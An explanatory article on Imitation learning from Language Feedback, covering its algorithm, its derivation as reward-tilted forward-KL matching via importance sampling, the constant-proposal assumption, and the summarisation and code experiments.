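# Fine-tuning on critique-guided refinements as approximate inference and reward-weighted imitation

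## What is refine-then-imitate training?

Refine-then-imitate training is a method for improving a language model using written criticism. The model answers a prompt, and a person or another model criticises the answer. A second model, the refiner, uses the criticism to rewrite the answer. The first model then trains on the rewrite as if it were the correct response to the original prompt. It does not see the criticism during this step. The aim is for the model to produce something like the improved answer at the first attempt, without needing criticism. The best-developed version is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which researchers mainly at New York University published in 2023.

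In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human preferences, annotators compare two outputs and mark the better one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* that this mark conveys little information. It doesn't explain why one output was better, whereas a critique can name the fault. A critique can also take less work than a demonstration. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* that repairing a program may involve refactoring it, reading documentation and running tests, while a critic only has to describe the problem and a remedy. However, each critique applies to only one output, so ILF needs fresh critiques for every new batch, as the researchers concede in their Alignment Forum post, *Imitation Learning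 from Language Feedback*. RLHF instead stores people's preferences in a reward model that can score any number of new outputs.

### One training example

Chen and colleagues used MBPP, a collection of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Each task comes with three unit tests, short checks that a function returns the right value for a given input. The researchers put one test in the prompt as an example and held back the other two. They trained CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters.

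One prompt asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Its example says that the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7] should give 37. The first attempt was this:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The function returns 37 on the example because that list contains no zero or negative numbers. On a list such as [-4, 0, 3, 5, 9, 12], it returns -1 instead of 17. The critique points out that the code sums the three smallest numbers rather than the three smallest positive ones, and that it needs to "disregard negatives and 0".

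The refiner receives the prompt, the faulty code and the critique as one text and continues it with a new version. The refinement that Chen and colleagues print adds a single line before the sort:

```python
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

A refiner can produce many rewrites from the same critique, and Chen and colleagues sampled 30 for each task. Only the first row of the table below comes from their paper. The other rows and the second test list are invented to show what a batch might contain.

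| Refinement | Result on the prompt's example (37 is right) | Result on [-4, 0, 3, 5, 9, 12] (17 is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep numbers above zero, sort, add the first three | 37 | 17 |
| Keep zero and above, sort, add the first three | 37 | 8 |
| Drop all minus signs, sort, add the first three | 37 | 7 |
| Collect the positive numbers in a loop, sort, add the first three | 37 | 17 |

To select a refinement for each task, Chen and colleagues then ran the unit tests, discarded every refinement that failed one, and picked at random from the rest. Of the 128 tasks at this stage, 61% had at least one passing refinement, which left 78 training examples. For the Python task, the training example has the original prompt as input and the repaired function as the output to imitate, and it omits the faulty function and the critique.

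### The ILF algorithm

The prompt is x, the first attempt is y0, the critique is f, a refinement is y, and the model being trained (the policy) is π. In general form, one round runs as follows.

1. Draw a first attempt y0 from π for a prompt x. In the code version, run the tests and continue only if y0 fails.
2. Obtain a critique f of y0.
3. Draw N refinements from the refiner, which reads x, y0 and f.
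4. Score the refinements and choose one of them, y.
5. Store the pair (x, y), leaving out y0 and f.
6. After going through all the prompts, fine-tune π to produce y from x alone.
7. For a further round, go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned policy and collect critiques of its new attempts.

Step 5 distinguishes the method because it trains the policy to write the program from the task description alone. The refiner's task is easy by comparison, since it edits a nearly finished program and is given a description of the bug. If the critique stayed in the training input, fine-tuning would produce a better refiner instead. Chen and colleagues made their refiner this way, training a second copy of CodeGen-Mono on faulty programs and critiques from 44 tasks, with corrections that annotators had written by hand. Their experiment therefore used some demonstrations, but ILF itself requires only a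 refiner that works, and a sufficiently capable model may be able to refine programs with prompting alone.

Step 4 depends on the task. Summaries have no unit tests, so Scheurer and colleagues sampled five refinements of each summary and asked a language model whether each one incorporated the critique. They scored each refinement by the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over five wordings of the question, and kept the one with the highest score. This score measures how well a refinement follows the critique, so it reflects the quality of the summary only to the extent that the critique was sound and complete.

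The summarisation experiment also departed from step 1. The first attempts came from an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for that relative, so Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned plain GPT-3 instead. The critics were therefore correcting the mistakes of a different model from the one being trained.

### Origins

The core of the procedure comes from a 2022 workshop paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues. They drew 20 refinements per summary and chose the one whose embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning) was closest to that of the critique. Closeness was a sensible score for their 100 critiques, which they had written themselves and which often described what the improved summary should contain. The score did no better than random choice on the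 more varied critiques that hired annotators wrote for the 2023 study, so that study used a yes/no question instead. The workshop paper covers a single round and gives no mathematical account of what the training does.

Two companion papers followed in March 2023, one on summarisation and the other, submitted by Chen and colleagues on 28 March, on code. The papers named the algorithm Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), extended it to repeated rounds, and supplied the formal account. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in one journal article and reports that ILF beat fine-tuning on human-written answers in both domains. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* notes that Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 for training a harmless assistant, uses one round of the same pattern as its first step,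 with a model writing the critiques.

### Distributions, rewards and divergences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the answer has probability 0.2. A model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with output y. For simplicity, suppose the policy could write only three programs for the Python task. Program A has no filter, B keeps only numbers above zero, and C keeps zero as well. Before training, π might give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

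Fine-tuning here means *maximum likelihood* training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the outputs in the training set as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average of -log π(y | x) over the stored pairs. If the training set held ten answers to this prompt, eight of them B, one A and one C, the best-fitting policy would give B a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Because maximum likelihood reproduces the frequencies in the training set, the quality of an answer affects the policy only through the choice of what goes into that set.

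A *reward* R(x, y) is a number for how good output y is as an answer to x, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Chen and colleagues use the unit tests directly as their reward. But three tests cannot establish that a function works on every list, since a program that only returned stored answers for the tested lists would pass them all. It therefore helps to distinguish the reward from the selection score, which is a measurable stand-in used to choose which refinements to keep.

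Rewards become a distribution through the *target*, p*:

p*(y | x) is proportional to base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / T)

The base is some starting distribution over outputs, and the temperature T sets how strongly reward counts. Take equal base weights for A, B and C, and T = 0.48. Then exp(1/T) is about 8, the three programs have weights 1, 8 and 1, and p* gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. At T = 0.2 the share of B rises to about 0.99, and as T approaches zero nothing else keeps any probability. The base matters too. With the untrained policy as base and T back at 0.48, B would get only 0.47, barely ahead of A at 0.41. The 2023 papers write β for 1/T and have no base term, which is to say that all outputs start equal. (T is also distinct from the sampling temperature, a setting for how varied a model's outputs are, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.8.)

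The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, r) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / r(y) ), summed over all outputs y

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the arguments, because forward KL, KL(p*, π), averages over outputs from the target, while reverse KL, KL(π, p*), averages over the policy's own. If the target splits evenly between B and a second correct program D, which uses a loop, while the policy gives B 0.98 and D 0.02, the forward divergence is 1.27 and the reverse is 0.60, using natural logarithms. As the policy's share for D approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse levels off near 0.69. If the policy instead gives B and D 0.45 each and the remaining 0.10 to a faulty program that the target excludes, forward KL is only 0.11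 and reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to good outputs the policy neglects, and reverse KL to bad ones it produces. ILF's stated objective is forward KL, and minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood on samples from p*.

The trouble is that nobody can draw samples from p*. What ILF can draw from is the *proposal distribution* q, the distribution of refinements once first attempts and critiques have been averaged out:

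q(y | x) = Σ π(y0 | x) · P(f | x, y0) · P(y | x, y0, f), summed over all y0 and f

The middle factor is the critic and the last is the refiner. (In the code paper q also includes the test filters, but here it stands for refinements before selection.) *Importance sampling* is the standard way to estimate an average under one distribution with samples from another. It multiplies each sample's contribution by the importance weight p*(y | x) / q(y | x). If ten refinements of the Python task are two A, five B and three C, then q is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their plain average reward is 0.5. With a target p* of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the weights are 0.5, 1.6 and 0.33, and the weighted average is 5 × 1.6 / 10 = 0.8, exactly the average reward under p*. The correction works only if q gives some probability to every output that p* does, because weighting can't recover a program that the refiner never writes.

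### What the formal reading adds

Under the formal reading of ILF, the policy should converge to p* given enough data and a flexible enough model. ILF can also be described informally as a recipe for collecting better answers and copying them, but that description doesn't specify what the policy should converge to. According to *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, the benefit of the formal reading is that one can first define the target, and so the desired behaviour, and then separately work out how to sample from it.

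Either half can fail on its own. If the selection score rewards the wrong thing, even flawless training yields a policy with the same error. If the score is right but the refiner rarely writes what p* favours, the training set will misrepresent the target. Importance weights should correct this second fault, but computing q(y | x) would require summing over every possible first attempt and critique. Scheurer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that q is the same for all the refinements they draw, on the grounds that human critiques are of high quality. That assumption is doubtful for the Python task. B and D are both correct, so p* gives them equal probability if their base weights are equal. But if the refiner writes B nine times as often as D, a random pick among the passing programs will be B nine times as often, and the policy will learn to produce them in the same ratio.

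## How does fine-tuning on refinements become matching a reward-tilted distribution?

Scheurer and colleagues start with a target distribution for the policy and use importance sampling to derive ordinary fine-tuning on one refinement per prompt. The algebra is exact until they assume that q, the probability of sampling a given refinement, is the same for every refinement. Under that assumption, the policy learns the distribution of refinements, sharpened by the selection score, instead of the target. The two distributions can have almost the same average reward but contain very different good outputs, which matters because the researchers claim that ILF yields diverse good outputs.

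The 2023 paper uses exp(βR) in the main text but exp(R/β) in the appendix. A very large β therefore concentrates the target on the highest rewards in the main text, but means that reward barely affects the target in the appendix. The derivation below uses exp(R/T) throughout, so a low T always concentrates the target on the highest rewards.

### Four possible summaries

Suppose a Reddit post asks whether a tenant should report a broken window before moving out, and the policy can write only four summaries of it. (The letters here don't refer to the Python programs above.) Summary A leaves out the question. B includes the question but garbles a detail. C is A with the question added at the end, and D opens with the question and rewords everything else. C and D are equally good. The refiner usually starts from A and edits it, so it often writes C and hardly ever writes D.

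| Summary | Policy π | Reward R | Refinements q | exp(R/T) at T = 0.5 | Target p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.054 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.147 |
| C | 0.08 | 1 | 0.49 | 7.39 | 0.399 |
| D | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 7.39 | 0.399 |

### From the target to a loss

The target in the main text has no base distribution:

p*(y | x) = exp(R(x, y) / T) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(R(x, y) / T), summed over all outputs y

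In the example, Z is 18.5, and dividing the fifth column by Z gives the sixth. Strictly, this target is proportional to the exponential of quality, although Scheurer and colleagues describe it as proportional to quality. C has twice the reward of B but 2.7 times its probability, and at T = 0.1 it would have 148 times the probability of B.

They then ask for the policy with the smallest forward KL divergence from the target, averaged over prompts. For one prompt, the divergence splits into two sums:

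KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(y | x) log p*(y | x) − Σ p*(y | x) log π(y | x)

The first sum doesn't contain the policy, so training can't change it. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as minimising the second term, including its minus sign:

L(x) = −Σ p*(y | x) log π(y | x)

This is the *cross-entropy*, the usual loss in supervised learning. For the untrained policy in the example, it is 2.828. The constant part is 1.173, and the remaining 1.655 is the KL divergence. A policy that matched the target exactly would have a cross-entropy of 1.173 and a divergence of zero. The loss is exact so far, and its only unusual feature is that each output is weighted by its probability under p*.

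Earlier work used an objective of the same form. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016), by Norouzi and colleagues, trains models towards an "exponentiated payoff distribution", which is also exp(R/T) without a base. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) writes that method as a forward KL divergence from the payoff distribution to the model. The reward in that method measures how an output compares with a known reference answer, which ILF does not have. As T approaches zero, the target concentrates on that reference, and the method becomes ordinary training on correct answers.

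We also can't compute the loss directly, because it sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^225 texts of 48 tokens, the length limit for summaries. We can't estimate the loss by averaging over a few samples either, because nobody can draw them from p*. Even computing the probability of one text under p* requires Z, which is a sum over the same 10^225 texts.

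### Importance sampling

Scheurer and colleagues get around this by sampling from the refinements instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by q leaves the loss unchanged:

L(x) = −Σ q(y | x) · [ p*(y | x) / q(y | x) ] · log π(y | x)

The sum is now an average over q, so N refinements y1, ..., yN can estimate it:

L(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ w_i log π(y_i | x), with w_i = p*(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x)

In the example, the importance weights are 0.27 for A, 0.49 for B, 0.82 for C and about 40 for D. A sample of 100 refinements would contain, on average, 20 copies of A, 30 of B, 49 of C and 1 of D. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives the target's proportions of 5.4, 14.7, 39.9 and 39.9, so the single copy of D counts as much as all 49 copies of C.

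The correction is right on average but unreliable in any one batch. Only 4.9% of batches of five refinements contain D. In the other batches D has no influence, and when it does appear it dominates the estimate. Scheurer and colleagues recognize that the estimate is noisy when q matches p* poorly, and they give this as the reason for using critiques. Because a critique carries information about the reward, they expect refinements written in response to it to lie closer to p* than the policy's own attempts do.

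Refinements can be closer to the target in average reward without being closer in distribution, though. In the example, the critiques raise the average reward from 0.20 under the policy to 0.65 under q. But by *effective sample size*, a standard measure of efficiency, 100 weighted refinements are equivalent to about 6 draws from the target, while 100 weighted samples from the untrained policy are equivalent to about 10. The refiner has moved probability from A to C and halved D's already small probability.

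The weights still contain the unknown Z. *Self-normalisation* removes it by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch:

w_i = [ exp(R_i / T) / q(y_i | x) ] / Σ_j [ exp(R_j / T) / q(y_j | x) ]

Z appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This normalization introduces a small bias that shrinks as N grows. The researchers can draw samples from q but can't calculate q(y_i | x), so that term remains unknown.

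The researchers' *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* quote a reviewer of the merged journal article who objected that the mathematics is "interesting, but is not very related to the method", because importance sampling means dividing by q and the method never does. The researchers replied that they had mistakenly deleted the relevant explanation, which is that q is constant, and they put it back.

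### Dropping the weights

If q(y_i | x) is the same number for every refinement in the batch, it cancels just as Z did:

w_i = exp(R_i / T) / Σ_j exp(R_j / T)

Each refinement's weight now depends only on its reward and the rewards of the others in its batch. In a batch of one A, one B and three copies of C, at T = 0.5, A gets a weight of 0.04, B gets 0.11 and each C gets 0.29. At T = 0.1, the three copies of C together get 99.8% of the weight.

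Scheurer and colleagues finally let T approach zero. All the weight then goes to the refinement with the highest reward, y_best, and the loss becomes

L(x) ≈ −log π(y_best | x)

This is fine-tuning on the best refinement, which is what ILF does. (The last line of the 2023 derivation lacks the minus sign, and the 2024 journal article restores it.)

In the journal article, Chen and colleagues attribute this limit to sampling at low temperatures, which confuses T with the sampling temperature. The sampling temperatures in the experiments weren't low (1.0 for summaries), and T = 0 corresponds instead to choosing a single winner.

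### Is q constant?

Scheurer and colleagues justify this by saying that human feedback is of high quality, so the samples are "all equally good". But a refinement's quality is measured by the numerator of the weight, p*, while the denominator, q, is how often the procedure produces that refinement. C and D are equally good, yet q gives C 49 times the probability of D. The procedure also scores five refinements and keeps the best, which would be pointless if they were all equally good.

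The journal article softens the claim to "relatively constant". That seems unlikely for whole texts, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and small differences compound. If the tokens of one 40-token summary have a typical probability of 0.6 and those of another have 0.5, the first summary is about 1,500 times as probable. The summarisation reward lies between 0 and 1, so at T = 0.5 the factor exp(R/T) can vary by a factor of at most 7.4. At any moderate temperature, the part of the weight that the researchers discard would usually vary much more than the part they keep.

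A better defence of the assumption than the paper's is that, within a batch, a difference in reward eventually outweighs any fixed difference in q as T approaches zero. If one refinement has the highest score outright, the exact weights would pick it too, and the assumption does no harm. The summarisation score averages several probabilities, so exact ties between different texts should be rare. However, if one output has the highest reward of all possible outputs, the target at T = 0 consists of that output alone, leaving no diversity to learn. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, as correct programs do under unit tests, the target is diverse but the assumption matters again. In a batch containing one C and one D, the exact weights would count D 49 times as heavily as C, whereas ILF weights them equally.

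Even exact weights couldn't recover a text that the refiner never writes. Scheurer and colleagues generated summaries with nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, so some texts have no chance of appearing. The target has no base distribution, so it gives every one of these texts some probability at any T above zero.

### What the policy learns

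With the weights gone, an output's influence on training depends on how often the refiner writes it as well as on its reward. Given many refinements, the policy that fits best is

fitted(y | x) proportional to q(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / T)

At T = 0.5, the four products are 0.200, 0.815, 3.621 and 0.074. Dividing each by their total, 4.710, gives probabilities of 0.042 for A, 0.173 for B, 0.769 for C and 0.016 for D. Under the target, C and D each had a probability of 0.399.

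The fitted distribution is also reward-tilted, but its base is q. Dropping the weights therefore changes the target that ILF approximates, but the new target is still coherent. The variational derivation in the appendix of the 2023 paper gives the same product of base distribution and reward factor.

The formula assumes many refinements per prompt, but real batches are small. Weighting a batch by the rewards has the same average effect as *soft best-of-n* sampling, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with those weights as probabilities. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distribution of the chosen output approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also bounds the shortfall in average reward for rewards between 0 and 1. In the example, the bound is about 10% for five refinements and under 2%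 for thirty.

ILF for summaries uses ordinary best-of-n, which is a different rule from reward tilting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the tilted distribution, best-of-n and soft best-of-n as three separate mechanisms. Choosing the best of five refinements, with ties broken at random, would select A with probability close to 0, B with 0.031, C with 0.949 and D with 0.019. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a limit on how far best-of-n can move from the distribution it samples from, here the refiner. The KL divergence between the two is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.81 for five draws and 2.43 for thirty. The paper also points out that best-of-n never returns anything its source could not have produced, and that its chance of finding a rare output depends on that output's probability and the number of draws. For example,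 thirty refinements would include D only 26% of the time.

### The missing base distribution

The main-text target has no base distribution, which, taken literally, leaves it undefined. In the journal article, Chen and colleagues define the policy over all finite sequences of tokens. There are infinitely many of these, and with a reward of 0 or 1 each contributes at least 1 to Z, so Z is infinite and the distribution doesn't exist. Letting T approach zero doesn't help, because any task with one correct program has infinitely many (one can always add another comment), and no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite list.

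Limiting the length makes the sum finite, but nonsense still dominates it. Suppose that 10^60 of the 10^225 possible 48-token texts were good summaries with a reward of 1, and the rest were nonsense with a reward of 0. At T = 0.5, each good summary would be 7.4 times as probable as each nonsense text, but there would be 10^165 nonsense texts for every good summary. The good summaries would reach half the total probability only if T fell to about 0.0026. The four-output example doesn't show this problem because none of its outputs is nonsense.

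A base distribution solves that problem by making implausible texts improbable. It also affects how probability is divided among the plausible ones. With the untrained policy as base and T = 0.5, the target for the four summaries is A 0.353, B 0.274, C 0.298 and D 0.075. A, the worst summary, is still the most likely because the untrained policy strongly favored it and the reward at this temperature only partly overrides that. As T falls, the probabilities of A and B go to zero. C and D have equal rewards, so they keep their ratio from the base and the limit is 80/20, whereas without a base it would be 50/50.

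Which limit is right depends on what we want the policy to become. An even split treats all top-scoring outputs as equally desirable, even oddly worded ones. Including a base distribution preserves the policy's existing preferences among outputs with equal reward, such as its preference for C.

Seen this way, the assumption that q is constant does ILF a favour. It is a poor estimate of the weights, but it puts a base back into a target that needs one, and refinements are a reasonable base because a capable refiner writes fluent text. If someone could calculate q and restored the exact weights without also adding a base, the training set would lean towards whatever the refiner was least likely to write among the outputs that scored well. Sometimes that would be a neglected good answer like D. It could just as easily be a correct summary with a peculiar choice of words. (Later experiments do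 restore weights of this kind, with a base in the target.)

### A score that depends on the critique

The target distribution uses R(x, y), the quality of a summary y given the post x, but the experiment uses a score that also depends on the first attempt y0 and the critique f. Scheurer and colleagues argue that a summary's quality doesn't depend on how it was produced, but that a judge can assess it more easily when given the first attempt and the critique.

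The step requires that, once the post and the refinement are known, the first attempt and the critique add no information about quality. This assumption is reasonable, but Chen and colleagues misstate it when they formalize it in the journal article. They write that quality, refinement and post are independent of one another given the first attempt and the critique. If that were true, a judge would learn nothing more about a refinement's quality by reading it, and every refinement in a batch would deserve the same score.

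The slip is easy to fix, but the corrected condition is still about true quality, whereas the score measures how well a refinement follows its critique. The same summary can therefore score well against one critique and badly against another. The annotators reported that 92% of their critiques addressed all the important shortcomings, but they were assessing their own work.

The derivation treats the N refinements as separate draws from q, each with its own first attempt and critique, but in ILF they all share one first attempt and one critique and are compared only with each other. Suppose half of all critiques are vague and lead only to A, while the other half are precise and lead only to C. Then q is 0.5 for each, and tilting it by the reward at T = 0.5 would give C 0.88. But a batch produced from a vague critique contains only A, so ILF selects A, and the policy learns to write A half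 the time however low the temperature is. The fitted distribution calculated above is therefore a favourable case, because it assumes that refinements from different critiques are compared with each other.

### Unit tests as a filter

For code, Chen and colleagues use the unit tests as the reward, so exp(R/T) is exp(1/T) for a program that passes and 1 for one that fails. As T approaches zero, the target gives equal probability to every passing program and none to the rest.

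They also build the tests into the proposal distribution:

q_filtered(y | x) proportional to Σ π(y0 | x) · [y0 fails] · P(f | x, y0) · P(y | x, y0, f) · [y passes]

The sum runs over first attempts and critiques. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

Every passing refinement has a reward of 1, so exp(R/T) is the same for all of them and the temperature doesn't affect their relative weights. Importance weights would then correct only for how often the refiner writes each passing program, but the constant-q assumption removes that correction. A random pick among the passing refinements therefore keeps the refiner's proportions, which would be 98/2 if C and D were the only outputs that passed.

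Chen and colleagues remark that the filtered distribution is guaranteed to put more probability on correct programs than the policy does, which is true if some refinement passes. But this guarantee comes from the filter, so it would also hold if the programs had come from the untrained policy or anywhere else. The critique contributes passing programs for tasks on which the policy had produced none in 30 attempts.

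The journal article extends the filter to graded rewards by keeping outputs whose reward reaches a threshold. In the four-summary example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep B, C and D in the proportions 0.375, 0.613 and 0.013. Raising it to 1 would keep only C and D, in a ratio of 98 to 2. The threshold has roughly the same effect as the temperature, which is to control how much mediocre output is kept. Neither changes the balance between C and D.

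A similar imbalance is also likely in the code experiment. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to choose, from up to ten failing programs, one that looked easy to correct, and to repair it with as few edits as possible. They then trained the refiner only on repairs that changed less than about half of the program. A refiner trained this way should stay close to the first attempt. It will tend to add a missing line and will seldom rewrite the function using a different approach, even where a rewrite would be just as correct.

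### Does the method produce diverse good outputs?

Scheurer and colleagues write that reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises reward, whereas ILF produces a distribution of high-quality outputs from which users can draw a diverse set. The table compares the distributions from the example.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
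| Refinements, q | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.65 |
| Target without a base, T = 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.147 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.87 |
| Target with the policy as base, T = 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| Fitted with the weights dropped, T = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.173 | 0.769 | 0.016 | 0.87 |
| Target without a base, T → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Target with the policy as base, T → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
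| Fitted with the weights dropped, T → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |

At T = 0.5, the fitted distribution and the intended target have the same average reward to two decimal places, so measuring output quality alone would not reveal how much they differ. Ten samples from the target would include D more than 99% of the time, compared with about 15% for the fitted policy and 18% for the untrained policy. Training has made D, a fully correct answer, slightly rarer because the refiner produces D even less often than the untrained policy did.

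A different temperature would not help. Raising T restores probability to A and B, and lowering T removes it, but D never gets more than 2%. Because C and D have equal rewards, their ratio stays at the refiner's 49 to 1 at every temperature, compared with 4 to 1 under the untrained policy.

The claim about diversity is therefore true of the target without a base, but true of ILF only to the extent that the refiner's good outputs are diverse. If q had given C and D 0.25 each, the fitted policy would have split evenly between them, but nothing in the selection step favors an even split. With a score finer than pass or fail, selection can work against one. For example, if the judge rates C at 0.91 and D at 0.90, C is selected over D in every batch that contains both.

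ILF also stores only one refinement per prompt, so the policy never trains on two good answers to the same prompt. The policy can learn variety only by generalizing across prompts, for instance if some posts have summaries that open with the question and others have summaries that end with it.

Chen and colleagues are more careful in the journal article, where they write that the algorithm produces a dataset of high-quality outputs, which lets them train the model to generate diverse outputs with high rewards on average. Their experiments don't directly test even this claim. The closest evidence is that the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 59% to 68%. But a policy that writes the same correct program ten times also counts as solving the task, so this measure doesn't distinguish between the last three rows of the table, which would all score 100%. A direct test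 would count how many different correct solutions the policy produces per task before and after training.

The example also suggests an improvement that takes little extra work. With thirty refinements per prompt, one could group those that are essentially the same and pick at random among the groups that pass. D would appear in about a quarter of the batches and be picked in half of those, which would raise its share from 2% to about 13%.

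## What did the first experiments find, and where did the gains come from?

In both 2023 studies, one round of ILF produced a policy that beat the model that wrote the first attempts. The policy also scored slightly higher than one trained on human-written answers, but the difference was too small to be sure of. There is much stronger evidence that critiques improve refinements. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement carried over to the policy, because the best training answers didn't produce the best policies.

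### Summaries

Scheurer and colleagues used 5,000 Reddit posts for training and 698 for testing. For each training post, a hired annotator criticised an initial summary and also wrote an ideal one. Writing a critique took 183 seconds on average and writing a summary took 196, so asking for critiques saved little time.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the refinements, the human summaries and the uncorrected first attempts. Evaluators then ranked the models' summaries of the test posts alongside a human-written one. A model's win rate is how often evaluators ranked its summary above the human one, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% means equal quality. The win rates have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

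| Source of the summaries | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on first attempts | 27.3% | – |
| Instruction-tuned model that wrote the first attempts | 22.5% | – |
| Instruction-tuned model, best of 64 | – | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

ILF led training on human summaries by 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error of the difference, and by 0.6 points in the second. Evaluators ranked the same summaries from these two models both times, but alongside different competitors, and the win rates rose by 4.7 points for ILF and 6.5 for human summaries. They differed more between evaluations than between training datasets, which suggests that the two datasets worked about equally well. The researchers chose the training settings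 that worked best for human summaries, so the tuning didn't favour ILF.

ILF's 8.8-point lead over the instruction-tuned model is too large to be chance. But training GPT-3 on that model's first attempts, with no critique or rewriting, already gained 4.8 of those points. This is strange, because a perfect imitator would only have matched the instruction-tuned model's 22.5%. Training on refinements instead of first attempts gained the other 4.0 points, or 1.7 standard errors. With only 100 training examples, the model trained on refinements and the one trained on first attempts both scored 19.6%, below the instruction-tuned model.

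The largest gains came from selecting among many outputs at the time of use. Scheurer and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries, then used it to pick the best of 64 for each post. This best-of-64 procedure beat ILF when applied to the instruction-tuned model, without using any critiques. It reached 50.8% when applied to the ILF policy, level with the human summaries. The two best-of-64 results differ by 5.7 points, about two standard errors, which suggests that the critiques supplied something the comparisons did not. Both results required generating 64 summaries for every one used.

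The researchers also trained a model to write the critique first and then the refinement. Its win rate was 26.1%, ten points below that of ordinary ILF, and they attributed this to the difficulty of learning both tasks. Some later methods instead keep the critique in the training input, so the model learns to turn criticism into corrections. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained this way may follow critiques even when they are wrong.

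### Programs

The code study was much smaller. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on 78 refinements and tested it on 100 tasks, generating 30 programs for each. They report pass@1, the estimated chance that a single program passes all the tests, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Refinements (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
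| Repairs written by the annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the tasks | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's repairs from its own critiques, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| The same, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points over the untrained model. It beat human repairs by 3 points in pass@1 but had no lead in pass@10. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but with 100 tasks the standard error of a pass rate near 36% could be almost 5 points. A 3-point lead could come from three tasks that one policy always solved and the other never did. The 10-point gain is more convincing, particularly because the researchers tuned the training settings for every method except ILF, which used the settings chosen for the reference solutions.

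Chen and colleagues describe a rise in pass@1 from 22% to 36% in the abstract of the journal article. The 22% is the score of the model trained on reference solutions, which did worse than the untrained model.

The method also needed human work beyond the 78 examples. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques, 44 for training the refiner and 78 for the policy, but annotators had to criticise programs for all 128 tasks in the second group, including 50 for which no refinement passed. The total is therefore 172 critiques, plus the 44 repairs used to train the refiner.

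### Rewriting, critiques and selection

A refinement could be better than a first attempt because the refiner had a second try, because it read a critique, or because the selection step picked the best of several versions. To separate these causes, Scheurer and colleagues had evaluators compare each kind of rewrite with the first attempt on 500 posts. Crowd workers also checked whether each summary addressed the main point of the critique.

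| Summary | Win rate over the first attempt | Fixes the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewrite with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewrite with a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The best refinements had a win rate 19.1 points above 50%. Rewriting alone accounts for 9.4 of those points, the critique for 4.5 and selection for 5.2. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gains from the critique and selection are too small to be reliable separately, but their combined gain of 9.7 points is large enough.

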